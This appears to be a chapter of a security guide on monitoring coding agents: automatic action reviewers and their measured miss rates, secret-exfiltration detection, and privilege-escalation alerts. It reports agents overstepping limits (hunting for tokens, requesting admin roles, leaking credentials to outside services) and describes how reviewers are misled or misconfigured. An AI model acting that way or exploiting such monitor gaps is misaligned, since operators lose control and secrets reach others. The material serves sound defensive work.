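The second stage clears about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flags, but it also clears about 11% of the overeager ones. If the maintenance agent takes a million actions a month, 100 of them dangerous, the first stage alone would block about 85,000 harmless actions and miss about 7 dangerous ones. Both stages together would block about 4,000 harmless actions and miss about 17 dangerous ones. Few teams would tolerate 85,000 interruptions a month, but using the first stage alone could still make sense for a small class of actions, such as deleting databases, where one miss does more harm than many delays.

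The 17% is uncertain because it rests on few cases. If it means 9 misses out of 52, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sampled actions may also be easier to catch than overeager actions in general, since the sample includes only those that somebody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, it detected that a command would overwrite a branch's history, but accepted the user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change) as permission. That request didn't mention overwriting history. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

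An operator can reduce this kind of error by relying less on the reviewer to infer consent. If nobody should ever overwrite history on the company's code host, the operator can configure the host to block it, regardless of what anyone writes in the conversation. If an action is sometimes acceptable, employees can learn to name it, since "Force-push the branch `agent/4812`" is much less ambiguous than "tidy this up".

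### How OpenAI's Auto-review decides

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex works freely within the limits of its sandbox, and a review takes place only when it asks to cross them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests that trigger a review: running a command with wider permissions, reaching a blocked network address, editing files outside the permitted directories, opening a new website in the browser tool, or calling an external tool that requires approval. Requests to control desktop applications still go to the user.

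If the maintenance agent ran on Codex and needed a file from a website outside its allowlist, it would request access, and a second Codex agent would review the request. The reviewer reads a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. It weighs what the user wanted, the company's policy and the action's likely effect, then returns a decision with a rationale.

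OpenAI gives its reviewer much of the material that Anthropic withholds. OpenAI's reviewer could check job `abc123` against the earlier list of jobs, for example. But text planted in a web page can also reach the reviewer, as can the agent's own account of what it is doing. Neither company has published a test that isolates the effect of this choice. Anthropic's comparison on its overeager actions comes closest, but it used Anthropic's model and instructions.

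After a refusal, Codex must either find a substantially safer route or stop and ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews, end the current turn. The user can approve one retry of the exact action that was refused, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse if the company's policy doesn't let users waive the rule behind the refusal.

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times. With Auto-review, the agent stopped for a person only three times, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim that Auto-review makes such stops roughly 200 times less frequent.

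To measure false alarms, Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on requests that users had approved in OpenAI's internal sessions in March. It approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% aren't all false alarms, because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

The researchers tested dangerous actions with artificial cases because real ones are rare in OpenAI's traffic. The reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, refused 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the actions caused by prompt injection. The second figure covers running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. The researchers say that when the reviewer allowed deletions or tampering, it was mostly because the harm wasn't serious enough, and that they often agreed with its decision. That may be right, but it means the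 score depends on where they set the threshold for harm.

### Why nobody can rank the two from these figures

Anthropic and OpenAI measured different things, so a 17% miss rate at Anthropic and 9.7% at OpenAI do not show that OpenAI's reviewer is better.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions refused | 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by staff | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved |
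| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| Attacks missed | 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 0.7% of artificial prompt injections of three kinds |

Real overeager actions tend to be ambiguous because they grow out of a genuine request in a long conversation. Artificial cases can be much clearer, or deliberately harder, depending on who writes them. Anthropic's reviewer missed real overeager actions at three times the rate it missed artificial attempts to send data out, so the choice of test set can matter more than the difference between the two products.

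The false-alarm figures have different denominators too. A Codex sandbox handles most routine actions before any review, so the reviewer sees mostly unusual ones. If both reviewers were run on the same 720 requests, either could perform better. Anthropic commissioned an outside test of both products against the same attacks, but it covered only prompt injection.

A fair comparison would run both systems on the same recorded sessions, labeled by people who work for neither company. It would count every harmful action that got through, including actions inside the sandbox, which Auto-review never examines. An operator can do this on a small scale with a few hundred of its own agent's past actions.

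### Stated limits and later changes

Both companies warn against relying on the reviewer alone. Anthropic recommended in March and again in August that people continue to review changes to high-stakes infrastructure themselves. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a system to ever provide firm guarantees, and they say it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary, or do damage inside the sandbox.

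Neither reviewer normally examines edits to the project's own files as the agent makes them. If the maintenance agent introduces a security flaw while fixing the order page, the employee who reviews the change before merging it is responsible for catching the flaw.

In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, the outside commentator Zvi judged auto mode not entirely safe but much safer than skipping permissions, and pointed out that many people had been clicking "yes" without thinking. That judgment is a reasonable summary of the evidence for those users, but Anthropic itself says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who had been reading every command carefully.

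Both products have changed considerably since these tests. In March, Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that auto mode was available only on Team plans and needed an administrator's approval. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans, and current versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) describes an August release from OpenAI that added an option to turn on Auto-review for a single run and removed the old `--full-auto` option.

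Several changes to auto mode affect how an operator should set it up:

- The reviewer now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, where it used Sonnet 4.6 in March, so the March error rates may no longer hold.
- It also reads `CLAUDE.md`, the file of standing instructions in a project. Anyone who can edit that file can influence the reviewer as well as the agent.
- In March, the default rules blocked pushes straight to the main branch. The current defaults allow them, although the reviewer still checks the content for problems such as secrets.
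- An unattended run used to end when it reached the limit on refusals. Now the refused action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.
- Unattended runs start in manual mode unless the operator chooses otherwise, and in that mode Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval.
- If Anthropic's server should have reviewed an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

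The third change would matter to the maintenance agent's operator, who wants an employee to merge every change. If the operator had relied on the March default, an update would have removed that protection even though the company hadn't touched its own settings. Rules on the code host don't depend on the version of the agent software.

Claude Code applies ordinary deny and ask rules before the reviewer runs. The reviewer then applies hard denies, which nobody can waive in conversation, followed by soft denies, which an exception or a specific request from the user can override. Developers can add exceptions that override the company's soft denies, so a limit that must hold for everyone belongs in the company's managed deny rules. A new list of soft denies replaces all the built-in ones unless it includes the entry `$defaults`.

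Users can also state limits in the conversation, such as "don't push until I've looked at it", and the reviewer will block actions that would break them. But in a long session the software may shorten the conversation to save space, and if that removes the user's message, the reviewer will no longer enforce the limit.

### Decisions for the maintenance agent

Using the permissions from the previous section, the operator can assign one of four treatments to each kind of action. Any kind of action missing from the table is refused until someone adds it.

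| Treatment | Actions | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Read and edit code in the workspace; run the project's tests; read bug reports and test logs; install libraries the project already lists | Sandbox, read-only tokens and the internal package mirror |
| Review automatically | Push to an `agent/` branch; open a change request; change rows in the test database; run a shell command that no rule covers | The automatic reviewer, after the fixed rules |
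| Ask a person | Post a reply to a customer; empty or restructure a shared test table; add a new library; merge a change | A separate tool for each, which waits for an employee's approval |
| Never allow | Reach production; create keys or permissions; overwrite history; change hooks, build settings, logging or the agent's own rules | Missing credentials, blocked network routes and read-only files, with deny rules in front |

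For the actions in the last row, the deny rule is a weaker protection than the agent's lack of a credential. The rule gives the agent a clear refusal and leaves a record in the logs, but if the agent finds a command that the rule doesn't match, the missing credential still prevents the harm.

The first row contains a gap because tests can run any code and reach the test database. A test could therefore empty the shared table without the employee's approval that this otherwise needs. Giving each session its own copy of the test database closes the gap, since the agent can then damage only that copy. The operator can then move changes to test data into the first row.

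The third row has to stay short. If each of the agent's 5,000 monthly sessions produced one reply to a customer, employees would have to read about 170 drafts a day. That is too many for one supervisor, but manageable if each draft goes to the person who assigned the bug. Requests to empty a shared table should be rare. If they become common, the agent probably needs a better test setup.

When nobody is available to answer a request, such as at night, it should wait in a queue while the agent works on something else, and it should be refused if nobody answers before it expires. Claude Code has a similar timeout for when an agent in auto mode tries to delete a critical directory, such as the user's home directory. In the terminal, it refuses the command if the user doesn't respond within two minutes. If an employee approves a queued request the next morning, the harness should check that the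 facts behind the request still hold before running it, because a table that was empty overnight may now contain a colleague's work.

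## Detecting secret exfiltration

An action can pass every check described so far and still expose a secret. For example, the maintenance agent is allowed to run the project's tests without review. If a failing test prints the test database's password, the harness returns that output to the model, and the password can later appear in a session log or a reply to a customer. The operator therefore has to check the text that passes through a session as well as the actions.

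### Four events that people call a leak

People use the word "leak" for four events that call for different responses.

| Event | In the maintenance agent | Replace the secret? |
|---|---|---|
| A program reads the secret | The test runner loads the database password | No, if the company trusts the program and the program doesn't print it |
| The secret enters the model's context | A failing test prints the password | Yes, unless the company lets the model provider receive such data and controls who can read the session |
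| Something writes it to a log, file or reply | The harness saves the session | Yes, if anyone who can open the record has no right to the secret |
| It reaches an outside party | The agent posts a configuration file publicly | Yes, at once |

If a company rents its model from a provider, a secret leaves the company as soon as it enters the model's context. Whether that counts as exfiltration depends on the company's agreement with the provider. The secret also stays in the context, where the agent can reuse it. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes an agent that reads credentials to debug a database connection. When a later task requires a new document that includes the database's address, the agent copies the live credentials into it too.

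Secrets often enter an agent's context through debugging messages. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) examined 17,022 skills, packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability. The researchers searched the text and code for credentials, then ran the suspicious skills in a sandbox with fake credentials. They found 520 skills that leaked credentials, and debug output accounted for 73.5% of the flaws that developers introduced by accident. When a skill prints a key, the agent's harness passes it to the model, so the key no longer appears only on the developer's screen.

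A secret can also reach an outsider without entering the model's context. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* (Levine, Lejeail and Mooney) describes a malicious Claude Code skill that researchers at Datadog, a monitoring vendor, reproduced in a test. The skill's commands fetched the user's GitHub token and sent it to the attacker while Claude Code was still preparing the skill's text for the model. The model later refused to run the skill, but the attacker already had the token. A monitor that reads only the model's input and output would have missed the theft.

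A company may have only minutes to act after one of its secrets leaks publicly. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) reports an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November. An attacker's agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked application secret and used it to log in to a company's Microsoft cloud account. Five minutes after starting the search, the agent was copying data from the store where the company kept its other secrets.

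Deleting a published secret doesn't help much, because a repository keeps its old versions. In a test by GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, an agent recovered a key that the developer had removed in the very next change. Chen and colleagues found that credentials removed from 107 original repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies.

### Matching known formats

Many providers issue keys in a fixed format. Some Amazon Web Services keys, for example, begin with `AKIA`, followed by a set number of capital letters and digits. A pattern scanner checks text against a list of these formats. It is fast, needs little compute, and can identify the provider that issued a key.

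In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) ran three scanners on 400 artificial credentials of ten types and on 292,527 lines of real code from four projects.

| Scanner | Credential types detected, out of ten | Findings per 1,000 lines of real code |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Autopilot (Mishra's own) | 10 | 0.034 |
| Gitleaks | 8 or 9, depending on how the test credentials were made | 0.208 |
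| TruffleHog | 6 | 0.233 |

Mishra treats the findings in real code as false alarms. At these rates, an agent that wrote 100,000 lines a month would trigger between 3 and 23 false alarms a month, few enough for a person to check.

Mishra points out that the figures don't support a ranking. Each scanner detected either all the samples of a type or none, so the 400 samples amount to only ten cases. TruffleHog caught 67% of the credentials it covers when each stood alone in a file, but 83% in a realistic settings file. Many of the other scanners' findings came from the repository of Mishra's own tool, which is full of strings made to look like credentials. Without that repository, Autopilot had 10 findings, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27.

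Pattern scanners often miss passwords that people choose themselves, because these have no fixed format, and they can also miss disguised secrets. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of a Claude Code settings file. When a developer approves a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the whole command in that file, including any password in it. According to Apiiro, both Gitleaks and TruffleHog mostly miss passwords saved this way. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories with exposed real secrets, Claude had co-authored the change to the file. Approving commands in advance therefore weakens later checks and can also store secrets where an agent may publish them.

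The operator also has to decide where to scan. A repository scan covers only saved files, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that an agent can leak a secret in temporary output that nobody saves. GitHub (2025) scans the inputs of tool calls that go through its MCP server to public repositories, and by default blocks any call that contains a secret. Agents can also have GitHub scan code before they commit it, a feature that became generally available in May 2026 (GitHub, 2026). GitHub warns that scanning tool calls doesn't stop leaks of other confidential data or leaks through unscanned channels.

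#### What the counts of leaked secrets show

Most of the public statistics also come from pattern scanning. In its *State of Secrets Sprawl* report, GitGuardian (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. But commits grew by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

Commits made with Claude Code had a leak rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. The agent may not be the cause of the gap, because people who use coding agents may write more programs that connect to paid services, and so handle more keys. GitGuardian also stresses that developers decide what to accept and publish. It found that about 28% of incidents began outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, so the maintenance agent's operator should scan the issue tracker too.

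### Scoring randomness

Entropy scoring looks for strings that seem random, whatever their format. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

**H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ**

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the string that consists of character *i*. In `password`, the letter *s* makes up 2/8 of the string and six other letters make up 1/8 each. The score is (2/8 × 2) + 6 × (1/8 × 3) = 2.75 bits. The string `q7Zx2mKd` has eight different characters, so it scores 8 × (1/8 × 3) = 3 bits.

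The two scores are close because a string of eight characters can't score above 3. Scanners therefore usually apply the method to longer strings, such as 20 characters or more. The formula also ignores the order of the characters, so `abcdefgh` scores 3 bits as well. This explains one of the false alarms from Mishra's scanner, whose entropy rule flagged a list of the characters that web addresses may contain.

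Entropy scoring can find a random key even when no pattern covers its provider. It misses weak passwords, and it flags harmless random-looking text such as file checksums and commit hashes. An agent's tool results contain many of these, so a high score is better used to trigger a second check than to block. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes such a check for pattern scanners, using a language model to sort the candidates into real secrets and false alarms.

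### Checking whether a key still works

A scanner can check whether a key still works by making a harmless request with it, such as asking the provider who owns the key. If the provider accepts the key, an attacker could use it too. Radware's *The New .env* reports such tests on keys found in agents' instruction files on GitHub. Of the keys whose tests gave a clear result, 60% still worked, including some for production databases.

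A secret can still be dangerous when a validity test fails or can't be run. For example, an outside scanner can't test the password to a database on the company's internal network because it can't reach the database. GitGuardian estimates that a team that prioritizes only keys it has confirmed as live would miss 46% of critical secrets. GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements* describes a way for staff to record whether a key in a company-defined format is active, because they may know this when an automatic test can't determine it.

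The check is useful for deciding which keys to replace first. It can't show whether anyone has already copied them.

### Planting decoy credentials

A honeytoken is a realistic decoy credential that the operator puts where an intruder might look, with an alarm for any attempt to log in with it. *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that these alarms are reliable because nobody has a legitimate reason to use the decoy. They also reveal a theft the operator missed if the thief later tries to use the decoy. Decoys made from a standard template are weaker because they lack the names and other details of the company's real credentials.

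An operator can also search the agent's replies and tool calls for the decoy's exact text, which gives an alarm before anyone tries to log in. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, estimate how often this works. If an attacker takes one credential at random from *m* real ones and *k* decoys, and the detector misses a leaked decoy with probability *β*, then:

**chance of detection = k ÷ (m + k) × (1 − β)**

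With three real credentials, three decoys and a 1% miss rate, the chance of detection is 49.5%. With nine decoys it rises to about 74%. The formula assumes the attacker can't tell which credentials are real. An attacker who takes the whole file takes the decoys too, so detection is much more likely.

In Chauhan and Revankar's tests with planted instructions, a search for decoys caught 30% of attacks and raised no false alarms. A filter on incoming text caught 60%, with a 15% false-alarm rate. Together they caught 82%, with the same 15% false-alarm rate. A system that also monitored the model's internal activity caught 94%, with 1.8% false alarms, but most companies can't monitor the internal activity of a model they rent. In 50 invented long conversations, decoys caught only 6% of leaks, while a score that accumulated over the whole conversation caught 90%.

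These are small laboratory tests, and they don't cover secrets passed in tool-call arguments, which is how agents often use credentials. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* finds that there is still no benchmark for leaks under realistic development conditions.

### Inspecting egress and chat replies

The proxy that limits the agent's network access can also inspect traffic for secrets being sent to permitted servers. It has to decrypt the traffic first, and then it relies on the same patterns and scores as any other scanner.

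Egress inspection also doesn't cover the agent's chat replies to users, which travel over the connection the agent needs for ordinary answers. NVIDIA's testers obtained credentials through the chat despite the network limits.

An operator should therefore scan replies before anyone receives them. Levine and colleagues recommend masking credentials in replies while allowing the agent to pass one to an authorised tool when a task requires it. For the maintenance agent, the scan should run before an employee opens a draft reply, since the employee may have no right to see the secret either. The scan should also cover replies to questions about past sessions, because an agent may answer "What tool calls did you make?" by copying a password from an old log.

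One alert at Datadog fires when a request that looks like attempted theft is followed by sensitive tool output in the same session. The team limited the alert to credentials and some kinds of personal data because ordinary email addresses appear in routine work. The alert gives responders a possible exfiltration route to investigate, but it doesn't prove that any data left. To prove that, they need a reply that contains the sensitive value or a record of a request that sent it to an unauthorized recipient.

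### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow tracking attaches a label to data at its source and carries it through every later step. The label can list who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter combination of their labels, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) writes as:

**label(result) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)**

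Suppose engineers and operations staff may read the source code, but only operations staff may read a configuration file. Only operations staff may then read a summary of both. Before the agent sends the summary, the harness checks that every recipient may read it. If the agent tries to put the summary in a reply to a customer, the harness blocks the reply.

Information-flow control tracks data by label and doesn't depend on what a secret looks like, so it can protect passwords, screenshots and customer lists as well as keys. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a design in which messages, tool arguments and tool results all carry labels, and a tool call runs only if its labels satisfy the policy. *Parallax* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a credential file and puts the contents in a web request. The file's label still applies to the request,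 however many steps come between.

A language model mixes everything in its context, so nobody can tell exactly which inputs shaped a sentence. A cautious system therefore gives each output the labels of every input in the context. After reading the configuration file once, the maintenance agent couldn't even tell a customer that the order page works again. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this problem "label explosion".

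One remedy is to keep sensitive content out of the main model. The harness stores the file as a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can tell a tool to use `CONFIG_1` without receiving the contents, so its context stays free of the label. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts such designs, whose guarantees are deterministic, with designs that use another model to judge where the data went. Variables work well for a password that the agent only has to pass on, but less well for source code, which the agent has to read in order to fix.

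### Checks that depend on the destination

The destination alone can determine whether a push is a leak. For example, the maintenance agent should push the company's code to the private repository, but pushing the same code to a public repository would leak it. Anthropic has added rules to auto mode that distinguish secrets from other confidential data, and the reviewer checks whether a push's destination is public, private or trusted.

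| | Company's private repository | Public repository |
|---|---|---|
| Code already public | Allow | Allow |
| Confidential code | Allow | Block |
| Passwords and keys | Block | Block |

The reviewer blocks secrets even from private repositories because everyone with access could use them. According to Anthropic's documentation, making a repository private never makes it an acceptable place for secrets or personal data. The reviewer also treats public sites for sharing text and code as outside the company unless an administrator names one as trusted.

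One of Anthropic's own agents tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt to publish it and asked the user what to do. A scanner might well have found nothing, because a report can be confidential without containing any keys.

Outside Anthropic, many similar uploads succeeded. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes findings by the security company Glow. Developers had asked agents to show that a visual change worked. The agents couldn't attach images to a private change request from the command line, so they put the screenshots in public repositories and linked to them. In 93% of cases the repository was under the developer's username, not the company's account. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from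 tech companies* puts the number of affected organisations at 343 and reports that one manufacturer's security team missed images of billing records because they were under a developer's username. Scanning the company's own repositories couldn't have found them. A rule against creating public repositories would have stopped such an upload.

Anthropic classes sending code or secrets outside as a hard deny, so a user who wants such an upload has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This prevents the reviewer from mistaking a vague request for permission, but the reviewer still has to recognise the upload as exfiltration. In March, it missed 5.7% of the artificial exfiltration attempts. Apollo Research, a safety testing company, later tested it with a mix of attacks that included data theft. After Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about repositories and data, its miss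 rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Two details of the configuration can undo this protection:

- The exfiltration rule is the only built-in hard deny. A company that writes its own list without the entry `$defaults` deletes it.
- The reviewer assumes that a repository is private unless its host, its name or the conversation indicates otherwise. It reads the agent's commands but not their output, so it won't learn the answer if the agent looks up the repository's status. The user can state in a message that the repository is public.

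### The NordLayer case, method by method

In November 2026, TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reported a case from NordLayer, a security vendor. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed code changes. The project's instructions directed it to a GitLab access token in a configuration file, which also held production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business analysis service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks and sent its contents to an external AI service each time. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it listed all the computer's environment variables and exposed more credentials.

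The file is missing from the fresh copy, which suggests that it was never in the repository. If so, the methods would have performed as follows.

| Method | Would it have fired? | When |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern scan of the repository | No, because the file wasn't there | Never |
| Pattern scan of tool results | Yes, if it covered GitLab tokens | Session 1, before the file reached the AI service |
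| Entropy scoring of tool results | Probably, on the random tokens | Session 1 |
| Check for live keys | Only after another method had found them | Session 1 at the earliest |
| Alarm on a decoy login | No, unless somebody tried the decoy | Perhaps never |
| Search for a decoy's text in requests to the model | Yes, with a decoy in the file | Session 1 |
| Egress check by destination | No, if the company permitted the AI service | Never |
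| Egress check by content | Yes, if it could decrypt the request and recognise a secret | Session 1 |
| Labels | Yes, if the AI service had no right to read the file | Session 1 |
| Check on the destination of a push | No, because the assistant pushed nothing | Never |

An automatic reviewer might not have helped. Anthropic's design, for example, doesn't review file reads. It would have reviewed the command that listed the environment variables, but only after the ten sessions. The report doesn't identify the assistant, so this applies to Anthropic's design, not to the product in the case.

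Even an alert in the first session might not have ended the exposure. The project's instructions told the assistant to fetch a token from that file, so a team could have dismissed the alert as expected. A useful alert would have listed the production passwords separately, since the task didn't need them. Masking every value would have broken the task, which needed the token. The lasting fix is to keep the credentials away from the agent, as a broker does.

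NordLayer sells AI Scout, the monitoring product that found the case. According to TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'*, AI Scout can warn about, redact or block sensitive prompts before an employee submits them. The case is one vendor's account of one unnamed company, so it is evidence of how such a leak can happen but not of how often.

Nobody reported that an attacker had obtained the credentials, but they were long-lived and the assistant had repeatedly sent them to an outside service. The assistant eventually wrote, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output", and advised replacing them. That advice was sound unless the company had an agreement covering such data, but it came three weeks late. Any replacement should include the credentials in the environment variables as well as those in the file.

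## Detecting privilege escalation

The NordLayer assistant read production passwords that its task didn't require. An agent that logs in with such a password escalates its privileges, because nobody granted it that access for the task. Security tools have long looked for escalation through software flaws, such as a bug that gives an ordinary user an administrator's rights. An agent can often escalate without a flaw, because it may find a working token in a file.

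### Five forms and their signals

| Form | Observable signal | Log that holds it | Likely innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a credential found along the way | A login with a credential that nobody issued to the session | The service's login records, matched with the log of the sandbox's connections | The project's tests log in with an account of their own |
| Requesting a wider role than the task needs | The role permits operations that the user didn't mention | The cloud provider's log of permission changes | The provider has no ready-made narrower role |
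| Changing its own permission settings | A write, or a refused write, to the agent's settings or cloud role | The operating system's file log or the cloud provider's log | A user asked the agent to stop prompting for test runs |
| Delegating to an agent with more access | A helper performs an operation that the first agent may not | The harness's record of handoffs and the cloud's record of issued tokens | The company gave that job to a separate agent on purpose |
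| Reaching machines or data that belong to others | A connection outside the task's list, or a change to something with another owner | The proxy's log and the service's audit log | A library has moved to a new server |

The first form usually begins with a search, so an operator has a chance to act before the agent logs in anywhere. In the incident Anthropic calls "credential exploration", the agent looked for other tokens after an authentication error. Auto mode blocks such a search because the tokens might belong to a different task. Its default rules also forbid scanning credential stores for usable tokens, with an exception for standard login procedures.

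An agent that searches for credentials leaves commands such as `grep -r TOKEN` in the session log. An agent fixing a bug in the login page might have a good reason to run the same command, so the search alone should trigger only a low-priority alert. The alert should be urgent if the agent is refused a login, searches for credentials, and then logs in with a different one. The operator also has to log searches that never reach a reviewer, such as those made with Claude Code's built-in text search.

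For the third form, Anthropic's default rules block changes to the agent's own permission configuration. They also block the agent from installing login keys or scheduled jobs, which could keep access open after the session ends. The maintenance agent's settings are read-only, so an attempt to change them would show up as a refused write.

Delegation is harder to trace because the action appears under another agent's name. Suppose the company also has a release agent that can restart production services. If the maintenance agent asks it for a restart, only the release agent appears in the production log. The operator can trace the restart to the maintenance agent only if the harness attaches the original session's number to the request and the production log keeps it. The operator can then check the restart against the maintenance agent's permissions.

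An agent can also affect other people's resources through an ordinary service. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence agency, describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they had asked for, and couldn't reverse the change. Checking who owned each changed record would have flagged the removal, provided the service logged the owner.

### Comparing granted access with requested and used access

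All five forms come down to one comparison. The operator lists the operations and targets that the task requires, then looks for anything the agent requested or used that isn't on the list. If *G* is the access granted for the task, *R* the access requested and *U* the access used, then:

**excess = (R ∪ U) − G**

A service normally checks an operation against the credential's permissions rather than against *G*, and a credential often permits more than the task needs. The PocketOS token could delete volumes, so Railway's check passed, even though deleting a production volume was outside *G* for a routine staging task. A monitor that only counted refused requests would have missed the deletion, because Railway refused nothing.

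Access that a credential permits but the agent never requests or uses isn't escalation. It belongs on the list of faults to fix.

The operator has to record *G* independently of the agent. For the maintenance agent, *G* is the permission list at the start of the session plus anything an employee approves later. The agent's explanation can't add anything to *G*.

#### The billing role

Anthropic reports a case in which a user asked Claude to set up read-only billing access. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control at the root of the account, and auto mode caught the mismatch. Anthropic doesn't identify the cloud provider, but full control generally includes operations like these:

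| Operation | Did the user ask for it? | Does the role permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| View invoices and costs | Yes | Yes |
| Change payment details | No | Yes |
| Read the company's stored data | No | Yes |
| Delete servers and databases | No | Yes |
| Give roles to other accounts | No | Yes |

Only the first row is in *G*, so the other four are excess. A test of task success would pass, because an administrator can view invoices.

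The comparison has to cover requested access as well as used access. When auto mode stopped the grant, nobody had used the role. If the grant had gone through, the role might have sat unused for months, and anyone who took over the account in that time would have had full control.

A program can do half of this comparison by looking up every operation that a role permits. It shouldn't rely on the role's name, since someone may have added permissions to a custom role called "billing viewer". A person or a model has to do the other half, turning "read-only billing access" into a list of operations. Auto mode's reviewer had both the user's request and the command that named the role.

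Claude's choice could have been an innocent shortcut. A broad role works the first time, while a narrow one may take several attempts, and human engineers make the same choice under time pressure. The case shows that the reviewer can catch a gross mismatch, but how often it does so is unknown, because Anthropic publishes no count of the excessive role requests that got through, and its test results don't separate escalation from other overeager actions.

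The closest ready-made alert is described in *Persistence*, a page of Google Cloud's security documentation. It fires when an agent grants a role that Google considers sensitive, with medium or high severity depending on the role. But it fires only after the role has been granted, and it doesn't take the user's request into account. It would flag an agent that correctly appoints a new administrator and miss one that grants an unnecessarily broad but less sensitive role.

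### A rule for the maintenance agent

The maintenance agent may not grant roles at all, which makes its rule simpler:

```
for each event E in the code host, cloud and database logs:
    S = the session whose sandbox sent E (from the network log)
    if no session sent E: skip E

    if E used a credential that nobody issued to S:
        raise a HIGH alert
    else if E's operation and target are not on S's permission list:
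        if E succeeded:
            raise a HIGH alert
        else if S has had 5 such refusals in 10 minutes:
            raise a MEDIUM alert
```

Suppose the agent can't read a production log, finds a colleague's cloud token in an old test file and uses it to list the production servers. The cloud log records a successful request under the colleague's name, so from that log alone the colleague appears to have made it. The network log links the request to the agent's sandbox, and the rule raises a high-severity alert because nobody issued that token to the agent's session.

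The rule allows a few refusals because agents often try actions that turn out to be off limits. Five refusals in ten minutes suggest the agent is probing for access it doesn't have. Both numbers are guesses that the operator should adjust after reading a few weeks of refusals.

The project's own tests would cause a false alarm. One of them checks the sales report by logging in to the test database with a read-only account, whose password is in the project's test settings. At 02:14, the database records this:

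```
02:14  login  account=report_reader  from=sandbox-4812  result=ok
```

Nobody issued `report_reader` to the session, so the rule raises a high alert, even though the agent only ran the tests as instructed. If the agent ran the tests once in each of the 5,000 monthly sessions, staff would get about 170 of these alerts a day and would soon ignore them. The operator can prevent this by adding `report_reader`, for the test database only, to the credentials issued at the start of each session. Exempting the whole test database would be quicker, but the rule would then miss an agent that logged in there with a colleague's account.

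The rule also misses harm the agent does within its permissions. If a planted instruction makes the agent copy a configuration file into a draft reply, both reading the file and writing the draft are on its list of permitted actions. Only a check on the content, or a monitor that evaluates the whole session, could catch that.

### What cloud and identity platforms detect

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes alerts for agents that run on Google's hosting service, most of them still in preview. A watcher process monitors what runs in the agent's environment and reports, for example, commands that search for private keys or passwords. It also detects attempts to exploit three known flaws in programs that let Linux users act with higher rights, two in `sudo` and one in Polkit. Those three alerts would not fire if an agent logged in with a token it found. The watcher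 can take up to a minute to start, so it could miss the beginning of a session.

Google's other agent alerts come mostly from the cloud's audit logs, where the misuse of valid credentials leaves traces. Several match the forms of escalation in the first table:

| Google Cloud alert | What the agent did | Default severity |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous access to metadata service | Fetched a service account's token from the server that issues them | Low |
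| Token generation using signJwt | Created an access token for another service account | Low |
| Unauthorized service account API call | Made an unauthorised call to an outside project | Low |
| Excessive permission denied actions | Repeatedly tried changes across several services and got refusals | Medium |
| Service account self-investigation | Looked up its own roles and permissions | Low if authorised, high if not |

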